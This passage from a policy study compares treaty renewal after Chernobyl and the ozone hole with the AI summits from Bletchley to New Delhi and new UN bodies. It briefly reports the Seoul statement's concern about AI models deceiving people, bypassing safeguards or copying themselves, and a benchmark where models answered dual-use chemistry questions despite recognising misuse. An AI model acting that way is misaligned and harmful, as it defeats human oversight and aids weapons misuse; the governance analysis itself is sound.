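The conventions have lasted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The IAEA built a permanent emergency centre around the two conventions and regularly tests the system. In May 2005, for example, countries practised responding to a simulated accident at the Cernavoda plant in Romania.

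### What remained unregulated

The special session turned down several attempts to go further. The duty to notify did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers pledged to report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, even if no contamination was likely to cross a border. The conference referred that proposal to the Board to discuss later.

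Governments also left compensation unsettled. Western European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to pay. In 1988 governments linked the two existing treaties on nuclear liability. They negotiated larger reforms in 1997 and 2004, some of which did not take effect until 2015 and 2022.

The biggest omission was reactor safety. Austria's foreign minister told the session that the conventions were a first step and asked for universal safety standards, with international inspections to check compliance. Governments had heard suggestions for a safety treaty since the 1960s but had preferred recommendations. The IAEA updated its voluntary standards in 1988, but serious work on a treaty began only after members of the European Community called for a conference on nuclear safety, which met in September 1991.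 An expert group met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, still contained no international inspections or penalties. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. Its parties must keep a national regulator and meet general safety requirements, and every three years they report to one another and answer questions. Lawyers call it an "incentive convention" because it relies on each country's interest in a good safety record. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. Chernobyl had prompted faster agreement on warnings and assistance, for which drafts already existed. A safety treaty had no comparable draft in 1986, and it also asked governments to give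 up more. Either reason could explain the delay, and we cannot tell from this case which one does.

### Ozone: from a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light split off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the chlorine to react with another. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, and more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancers and damaging crops.

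The early steps to protect the ozone layer were a clear case of foresight, because they came before anyone had observed the predicted loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps. The UN Environment Programme set up a committee in 1977 to review the science, and treaty talks began in January 1982.

The talks soon split over whose industry would have to change. The countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community offered to cap production capacity, which would have cost its producers little for years because they had capacity to spare. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, committed countries to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but set no limit on any chemical. The same conference also passed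 a resolution calling for further talks on a CFC protocol, to be adopted at a diplomatic conference in 1987 if possible.

Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in the Antarctic spring. No model had predicted such a large loss. It soon became known as the ozone hole, and satellite maps made it easy to picture. It was a focusing event, but hardly a crisis, because few people lived beneath it and no government had to take emergency measures. The discovery depended on routine ozone measurements that the British had been making at Halley since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

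Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels and required industrialised countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. The subject and target year of the conference that produced the protocol were set before the ozone hole was reported, so the hole did not prompt the conference. Its effect on what governments agreed there is much harder to judge.

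### How much did the hole matter?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, gave the Antarctic ozone hole little weight. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he presented the Protocol as preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical. The negotiators worked from models of the global atmosphere and left Antarctica aside because scientists had not established what was causing the loss there. The dates support him on this point, since research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when delegates met in Montreal, and scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

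The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the hole changed the context of the talks even though it was not on the agenda. The agreed science did not require a 50% cut or any other specific figure, and knowledge of a large, unexplained loss made caution look more reasonable. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) stressed scientific assessment instead. Many of the relevant claims had circulated for years without persuading governments to act. They became hard to dismiss after NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies organised a large international assessment in the mid-1980s that combined them with the backing of scientists from many countries.

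Benedick attended the negotiations, which makes him a good witness to the agenda, though he also had an interest in a story about far-sighted diplomacy. The agreement to leave the hole out of the talks does not show that ministers ignored it. Litfin's explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it concerns an influence that delegates had agreed not to mention. The European Community was offering no more than a cap in March 1985 and accepted a cut of half in September 1987. The hole may account for some of that change, but the assessment and pressure from the United States also contributed. The American pressure was partly on a separate timetable, because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further.

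Industry had also shifted. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users of CFCs accepted the idea of international limits. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, indicated it could have substitutes ready in around five years if regulation created a market for them. Benedick stressed that these substitutes were not yet for sale when governments signed, so the treaty had to force industry to develop them. In a 1997 article on DuPont's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe gave more weight to profit. CFCs had become a cheap product with many makers, and the company could expect to earn more from replacements that fewer rivals could produce. The two accounts are compatible, because DuPont knew enough in 1986 to think that replacements were possible but had no reason to build the factories until a treaty was likely.

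The ozone hole probably had its greatest effect after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also declining over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later, governments agreed to end CFC production. The shock had led them to strengthen the Protocol, but only after scientists had explained the hole, and through a review that governments had already written into the Protocol.

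### How the Protocol renews itself

Under Article 6 of the Protocol, the parties must assess their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they call on panels of experts, which now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel asks the engineers and firms that use a chemical what could replace it and how soon. Parson saw a feedback loop in which stricter limits encouraged firms to develop alternatives, the panel reported them, and governments could then tighten the limits again.

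The parties can change the rules in two ways after an assessment. One is an adjustment, which changes the limits or dates for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. A party has to propose it six months before the meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them, and parliaments don't have to ratify it.

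Controlling a new chemical or creating a new institution requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Ratification can take years. Governments therefore kept their individual veto over which substances to list, though they gave it up over how fast to phase out a substance once it is listed.

The phase-out of the original CFCs shows how adjustments work. These were the limits for industrialised countries:

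| Decision | Limit on the five original CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996, except for essential uses |

The assessments of 1991 reported that ozone over the middle latitudes was thinning not only in winter but also in spring and summer, when people are more exposed to the sun. Substitutes were also arriving faster than expected. At their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, the parties therefore moved the end date from 1 January 2000 to 1 January 1996. The change became binding ten months later, on 22 September 1993. The parties also adopted an amendment to control HCFCs, a group of less harmful gases that were replacing CFCs. The amendment did not take effect until June 1994, and then only for the countries that had ratified it.

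Financial aid helped sustain cooperation under the Protocol. The 1990 London meeting created a fund through which richer countries pay developing countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years. Every UN member state is now a party to the Protocol, and the world has phased out almost all production of the substances it first listed. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 state around 2066.

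### The Kigali Amendment

As the Protocol phased out CFCs, many companies replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 some small island states proposed an amendment to limit HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed another. India, China and several Gulf states objected, partly because of the cost of alternatives and concerns about how well they would work in very hot climates.

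The parties took seven years to agree. American and Chinese leaders announced in 2013 that they would work together on HFCs, and negotiators later offered different groups of countries different timetables. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. Industrialised countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, while most developing countries have until 2045 and some until 2047. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and more than 160 parties have since ratified it.

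No sudden disaster came before Kigali, and the result was binding. It is the best evidence in these two cases that governments can strengthen a treaty without a new crisis. But they did so within a system that already had expert panels, a fund and annual meetings, and that owed some of its strength to the alarm over the ozone hole a generation earlier. As with the bank rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, an old shock can still influence a renewal that looks entirely planned.

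### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement could easily copy the Montreal Protocol's review schedule and its separation of quick adjustments from slow amendments, so proposals for review clauses on AI often cite the treaty. The conditions that made the schedule effective are harder to reproduce.

Harm from CFCs and from reactors can be measured, and scientists in rival countries could get much the same readings of ozone thickness or radioactivity. AI has no equivalent measure. A model's result depends on the test, the tools the model can use and how hard the testers try, and two governments could interpret the same result differently. An expert panel on AI would therefore have to agree on what to measure before it could tell governments whether to tighten a limit.

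The ozone case is closer to AI in its number of producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so in both cases a rule that binds those companies can address much of the problem. But every tonne of CFCs has to be made in a factory, whereas anyone with suitable computers can copy a model once its developer has published the weights. The main opponents in the ozone talks, the United States and the European Community, were also military allies, while an agreement on frontier AI would need the United States and China, which are not allies.

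The comparison between AI and the ozone layer may be weakest on substitutes. CFC customers wanted cold food and working spray cans and did not much care which gas provided them, so DuPont could switch gases and keep them. With frontier AI, customers are often paying for the same capability that creates the danger. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Models with safeguards and more specialised models can meet some of the demand, but a company that agreed to stop at a certain level of general capability would have nothing equivalent to sell in place of more capable models.

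Verification was easier for ozone too, although it has not been perfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists detected the violation from air samples, without entering a factory or relying on governments' declarations. Large data centres are visible from outside and use a great deal of electricity, but outsiders cannot tell from this what model a company is training or what the model can do. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the models, which China has been unwilling to give.

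Governments could borrow more easily from the Chernobyl conventions than from the ozone agreements. A duty to warn other countries of a serious AI incident requires no substitute product and no limit on development, and officials could draft it before they need it, as the IAEA did with its guidelines. They would have to define carefully which incidents trigger the duty. If the country where an incident began decides whether it matters to others, the duty will mainly bind governments that would have warned them anyway. Radioactive fallout eventually revealed the Chernobyl accident despite Soviet silence, but an AI system that had broken into foreign networks might leave no evidence that its victims could recognise.

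## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and they knew the next host before each one ended. They didn't need a disaster to bring them back, so the series is a good test of what scheduled meetings alone can achieve. The number of signatories roughly tripled, but the promises on safety became weaker, and the promise to agree on thresholds for severe risk disappeared.

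| Summit | Signatories | Main promise on safety | What became of the previous promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and write national policies to match | No earlier summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | An interim scientific report came out |
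| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Keep addressing risks to information and continue work on transparency | No mention of thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures | No mention of transparency or risks to information |

### Why Britain called the first summit

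Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. No AI system had caused a disaster by then. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said that officials had spent the months beforehand consulting hundreds of people and organisations in Britain and encouraging AI companies to publish their safety policies. Neither document explains how the government decided to hold the summit.

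OpenAI followed ChatGPT with the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and announced no summit. By then, scientists' warnings were attracting wide attention. An open letter in March asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Six days later, all three joined Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit eight days after that.

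The warnings were a form of foresight, but many were also reactions to the new models. Hinton and Bengio both said that recent progress had made them expect dangerous AI sooner. Other researchers had made similar arguments for years, and the British government had promised in its 2021 AI strategy to take the long-term risk from general AI seriously, but no summit followed. Sunak also had a national motive. In June 2023 he told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. This ambition helps to explain why Britain hosted the summit, but not why the summit took place in 2023, because a British government could have had the same ambition in 2021.

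Most likely, a sudden jump in AI capability made politicians listen, and specialists had an argument ready for them. The Bletchley summit opened eleven months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a new international forum. A demonstration of capability was thus enough to bring the United States and China to the same meeting and get both to sign its declaration. It did not produce anything binding, and Wilkinson and colleagues would say that only a crisis could have.

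### Bletchley Park: strong words and a list of hosts

In the declaration published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They justified the urgency by citing the speed of technical change and the growth of investment, and named no incident. Their commitments were much weaker than their description of the risks. Each country would write its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances.

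A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing. Neither China nor any Chinese company was on the list. Across the summit series, China has signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but stayed out of the narrower agreements on testing and thresholds.

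The UK Government (2023) announced on the first day of the Bletchley summit that governments had confirmed the next hosts. South Korea would help run a smaller meeting within about six months, and France would hold a full summit roughly a year after Bletchley. The French summit was delayed until February 2025, but the rest went as planned. The Seoul and Paris meetings therefore took place because of this plan, not because of any later event.

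### Seoul: a promise to define severe risk

The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 produced two main government texts. Leaders of a small group of countries adopted a declaration supporting the creation of AI safety institutes and networks between them (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). An annex on cooperation in AI safety science became the basis for the institutes' network. The next day, ministers from a larger group issued a statement containing the promise on thresholds.

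Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, signed the ministers' text at Seoul. Brazil, Ireland and China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul text, although the EU did. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that Chinese officials had attended the ministers' session without joining the agreement. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said only that the British hosts looked forward to continued engagement with China.

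The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help a terrorist or other non-state group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risks like these would be severe without suitable precautions, and to define the model capabilities that could lead to such danger.

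This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, and it had a deadline, but the promise was carefully limited. The ministers planned "to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics, and aimed to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit. They did not promise to agree on the proposals or to act when a model crossed a threshold. The British press release described the same passage as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that governments were going to set red lines. Anyone who read only the coverage would have expected much more than the ministers had offered.

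Even proposing thresholds would have taken a lot of work. For the chemical weapons risk, officials would first have had to decide what counts as meaningful help, and to whom, since advice that is useless to a chemist could be valuable to a novice. They would then have needed a test to measure that help and a score that would trigger a duty to act. The statement makes this harder by listing factors besides capability, including a model's safeguards, how widely people use it and the larger system around it. A model could therefore be below the threshold at release and above it a month later because somebody had removed its safeguards. Governments could reasonably want to consider all these factors, but somebody had to lead the work, and the ministers did not name a chair, a secretariat or a drafting group. The leading companies had promised the day before to publish their own thresholds, which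 may have made the governments' task seem less urgent.

### Paris: two refusals and a missing promise

When governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, they commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted their voluntary commitments. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) does not mention thresholds. Its own promises on safety take up one sentence, about transparency and risks to the integrity of information. Most of the text concerns access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and a new platform for AI in the public interest. It also repeats a commitment to the UN's planned scientific panel and dialogue.

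The promise had lost its main sponsors by then. Sunak left office in July 2024, and Joe Biden's administration, which had signed for the United States, ended three weeks before the Paris summit. France had given its meeting a new name and a wider agenda. The result fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because the summit opened a window on schedule but no proposal was ready. But the politics had also become less favorable, and even a good proposal might have failed.

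Shortly before the summit, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and the shock pushed governments towards rivalry. At the summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states, as the German broadcaster DW reported. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the later Indian summit from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that he also dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The shock of ChatGPT had helped to start the series of summits, so the same kind of event can evidently lead to either cooperation or rivalry. The result may depend partly on whether people first see a new model as a danger or as a competitor's success.

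The United States and Britain declined to sign. No American official gave a detailed reason in public. The Indian news site The Wire cited a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said the wording on international governance had deterred the Americans. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what the administration said about global governance a year later. The statement lists coordination in international governance among its priorities, and its support for the UN process would have been a further difficulty.

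A spokesman for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security, according to DW. The Wire also quoted Starmer's office as saying that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. Taken at face value, Britain wanted a more demanding text, while the United States wanted a less demanding one. Satisfying both would have been difficult, and the hosts do not appear to have found wording that did.

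Reports differ on how many governments signed in Paris because some joined late. The official list from the time has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Wire counted 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories.

### New Delhi: who signed, and what

Many reports of the New Delhi summit give the number of signatories as 88, which was the correct total for countries and organisations combined on the day the declaration came out. Malay Mail (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the same total. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Three days later, Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories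 reach 91* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU, which matches the later total except that it leaves out the UN agency. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

The United States and Britain both signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did China, Russia and Iran, but the signatories did not agree to do anything difficult. One of the declaration's seven thematic sections is about secure and trustworthy AI. In it, governments recognise the importance of security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry, and they welcome a shared online collection of testing tools and good practices. The declaration uses the word "voluntary"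 ten times but never uses "safety" or "governance", and it does not mention catastrophic harm or thresholds.

India delayed publication of the summit statement by a day to collect more signatories. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*, an AFP report, quoted the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February that officials in Brussels circulated, differs from the final version only in small corrections of spelling and grammar. It already contained all the voluntary and non-binding wording, so nobody added those words in the last days to win over the American delegation. Someone may have added them earlier for that reason, since the draft was itself a revision, but confirming this would require drafts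 from January.

The wording at least made it easy for the United States to sign. The day before the declaration came out, the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to the Indian news site ThePrint. An administration with that view could not easily have joined the Paris statement, but it could accept a text that repeatedly stated how little it required. Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. No American official has publicly given the wording as the reason for signing, so that explanation is an inference, though a strong one.

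Britain's signature on the New Delhi text is harder to explain. That text is vaguer about global governance than the Paris one and does not discuss national security in any detail. If Britain really refused to sign in Paris in 2025 because of those two issues, it should have refused in 2026 as well. Either the government had become less demanding or its public explanation in Paris was incomplete.

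Critics thought the declaration achieved too little. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported complaints that it was too generic to protect the public. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, found "gaping silences" in it. Companies made separate commitments at the summit to share data on how people use AI and to improve models in neglected languages. TIME noted that these commitments did not explicitly mention earlier attempts to coordinate government action on risk. China signed the declaration but was barely present at the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

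Another view is that the agenda changed because the membership did. Brookings attributes the move from safety to wider use of AI to a fear in many countries that regulation, cost or unsuitable products will shut them out of the technology. About 300,000 people came to New Delhi, while the first summit was a closed event. For a government whose citizens have little access to AI, a declaration about access may matter more than one about models that only a few American and Chinese companies can build. That is a fair reason to widen the agenda, but it does not explain why the signatories left out a commitment on severe risk that many of them had already made in Seoul and that would have taken a sentence or two.

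### The scientific report

Bletchley's more durable results are outside the declarations. At the summit, governments asked Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with contributions from nearly a hundred experts. A second edition came out in February 2026, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi.

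In Seoul, ministers promised in the same statement to support further editions of the International AI Safety Report and to work on risk thresholds. Only the report survived two changes of government in the countries that had done most to start it, probably in part because it had a chair, staff in the British institute and a publication date tied to each summit. It also required less of governments, because it summarises evidence without recommending policies. A minister can welcome a report on dangerous capabilities without having to decide what to do about any particular model.

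Thresholds did return in the report as a subject of research. According to Brookings, the 2026 edition discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which work as triggers. The edition also acknowledges immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence. Those gaps are a reasonable scientific explanation for why governments had not set a numerical threshold by February 2025. But a lack of evidence would have justified a progress report or a later deadline, and the Paris statement contained neither.

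### The institutes and their network

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched the first AI safety institute and the United States created its own. Congress allotted the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, far less than Britain had committed to its own. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco, building on the statement of intent from Seoul.

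Nearly all the names have changed since. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, still AISI, in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that a related group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations had also dropped "safety" from its name. By October the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The international network dropped "safety" at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts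 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The renamed American centre still does much the kind of testing that governments had in mind at Bletchley, and a government hostile to the language of safety chose to expand that work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could find out what the models could do when unrestricted.

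One of the centre's later projects relates closely to the first risk on the Seoul ministers' list. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI to measure how much a model helps someone whose questions could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about two-thirds of the time. In most cases the models answered even when they had recognised that the information could be misused. A government setting a threshold for chemical weapons could start from results like these, but it would still have to choose the score at which to act, and no summit has taken up that question since Seoul.

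The centre is also fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research, with staff reporting to the White House. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. The White House said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move may give the testers more influence, but it gives other governments less reason to treat their results as independent.

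The network's output has been technical and modest. Members began joint testing in November 2024 with a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. Later tests covered other languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) sets out what members agreed on and what remained open. They met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guide to good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide is mainly for independent testers and covers how to define a test's purpose, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. Much of it is about making results comparable, including details such as how long a model may work on a question and how strictly testers mark its answers.

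Any shared threshold would depend on this kind of work, so the institutes have been helping to make the Seoul promise achievable, although nobody has asked them to keep it. The Canadian institute has also argued for as much openness as possible about how testers reach their results, except for details that could help an attacker. An American centre that has stopped publishing will struggle to meet that standard.

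The network had ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, and neither was India, which had hosted the largest of the summits five months earlier. An agreement on methods within the network would therefore leave out China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

### Did the summits keep safety work alive?

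The series can be read favourably as having preserved the habit of meeting and a set of institutions while the most powerful government involved had turned against the original idea. The United States refused to sign in Paris but returned a year later. If the summits had depended on enthusiasm, they might have ended in 2025. Regular summits also give people outside the main negotiations a chance to meet. In New Delhi, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined a session on safety with Mathias Cormann, secretary general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records them discussing incident reports, better testing tools and a new safety network in South-East Asia. Cormann said that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit their systems. Few of these ideas reached the declaration, but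 officials could return to them if a crisis made governments more ambitious, much as finance ministers returned to the Financial Stability Forum in 2008.

On the less favourable reading, governments kept the meetings going by giving up their purpose. The Bletchley signatories named catastrophic harm as a risk, and the Seoul ministers set themselves a task, but their successors in Paris and New Delhi took on nothing comparable. By the grades of renewal, Seoul was a small step towards strengthening, and the next two summits were meetings with less demanding texts. Isabella Wilkinson and colleagues would expect this, and Wilkinson told TIME at the New Delhi summit that full global consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality".

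It is also doubtful how much the surviving institutions owe to the summits. The scientific report clearly owes them something, because each edition came out in time for one. The institutes' network began at the Seoul summit, but its main meetings since then have been in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul again, when no summit was taking place. Two of them coincided with large scientific conferences. National governments pay for the institutes and can close or rename them regardless of what a summit decides. If the summits stopped, the network would probably continue, but the report would need another deadline.

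Both readings are largely right, but they describe different effects of the schedule. Regular summits reliably brought governments back and gave the scientists a date to work towards, but they did not get governments to keep a difficult promise after the politicians who made it had left office. The Montreal Protocol's schedule worked much better, probably because it gave the parties a fixed task as well as a date. The AI summits have only a set host and month, and each host can choose a new subject.

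Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The word "safe" has returned to the programme, whose two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

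The Federal Council published these plans on 12 August 2026 without mentioning the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. The Swiss minister Albert Rosti has said he wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue, which could include a fixed task that passes from one host to the next. Thresholds are not among the announced priorities. A government that wants them on the agenda has until June 2027 to write the proposals that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have before the Paris summit.

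## Planned processes at the United Nations and the Council of Europe

While the AI summits moved from host to host, the United Nations and the Council of Europe were building arrangements with written mandates. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Both organisations had plans for AI before ChatGPT came out, and no disaster had prompted those plans. These processes come closer to pure planning than any other international response to AI, so they are a good test of how far planning can get by itself.

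### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2020 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would set up an advisory body on AI, but he did not appoint its 39 members until October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. He had announced the plan before ChatGPT's release, though the sudden interest in AI probably helped him carry it out. In 2021 he also proposed a Global Digital Compact, a statement of principles on digital technology, including AI, for world leaders to adopt at a future summit. They adopted it about a year later than he had first suggested.

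The advisory body published its final report in September 2024. According to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), the report's first recommendation was a group of scientific experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The draft Compact already included that proposal, and the General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September. It committed governments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but left the details to further talks.

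Governments used those talks to narrow the scope. A June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. The 17 July revision applied the limit directly to the panel and the dialogue, and excluded AI for military purposes from their scope. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' guide to the panel.

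### How the panel and the Dialogue work

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

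The Assembly approved the list, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier, cast one of the two votes against. The members, whose terms began in February 2026, include two Americans, two Chinese, and experts from Russia, India and Iran. Neither China nor India belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so the panel is one of the few bodies where experts from all the main AI powers must agree on a common text.

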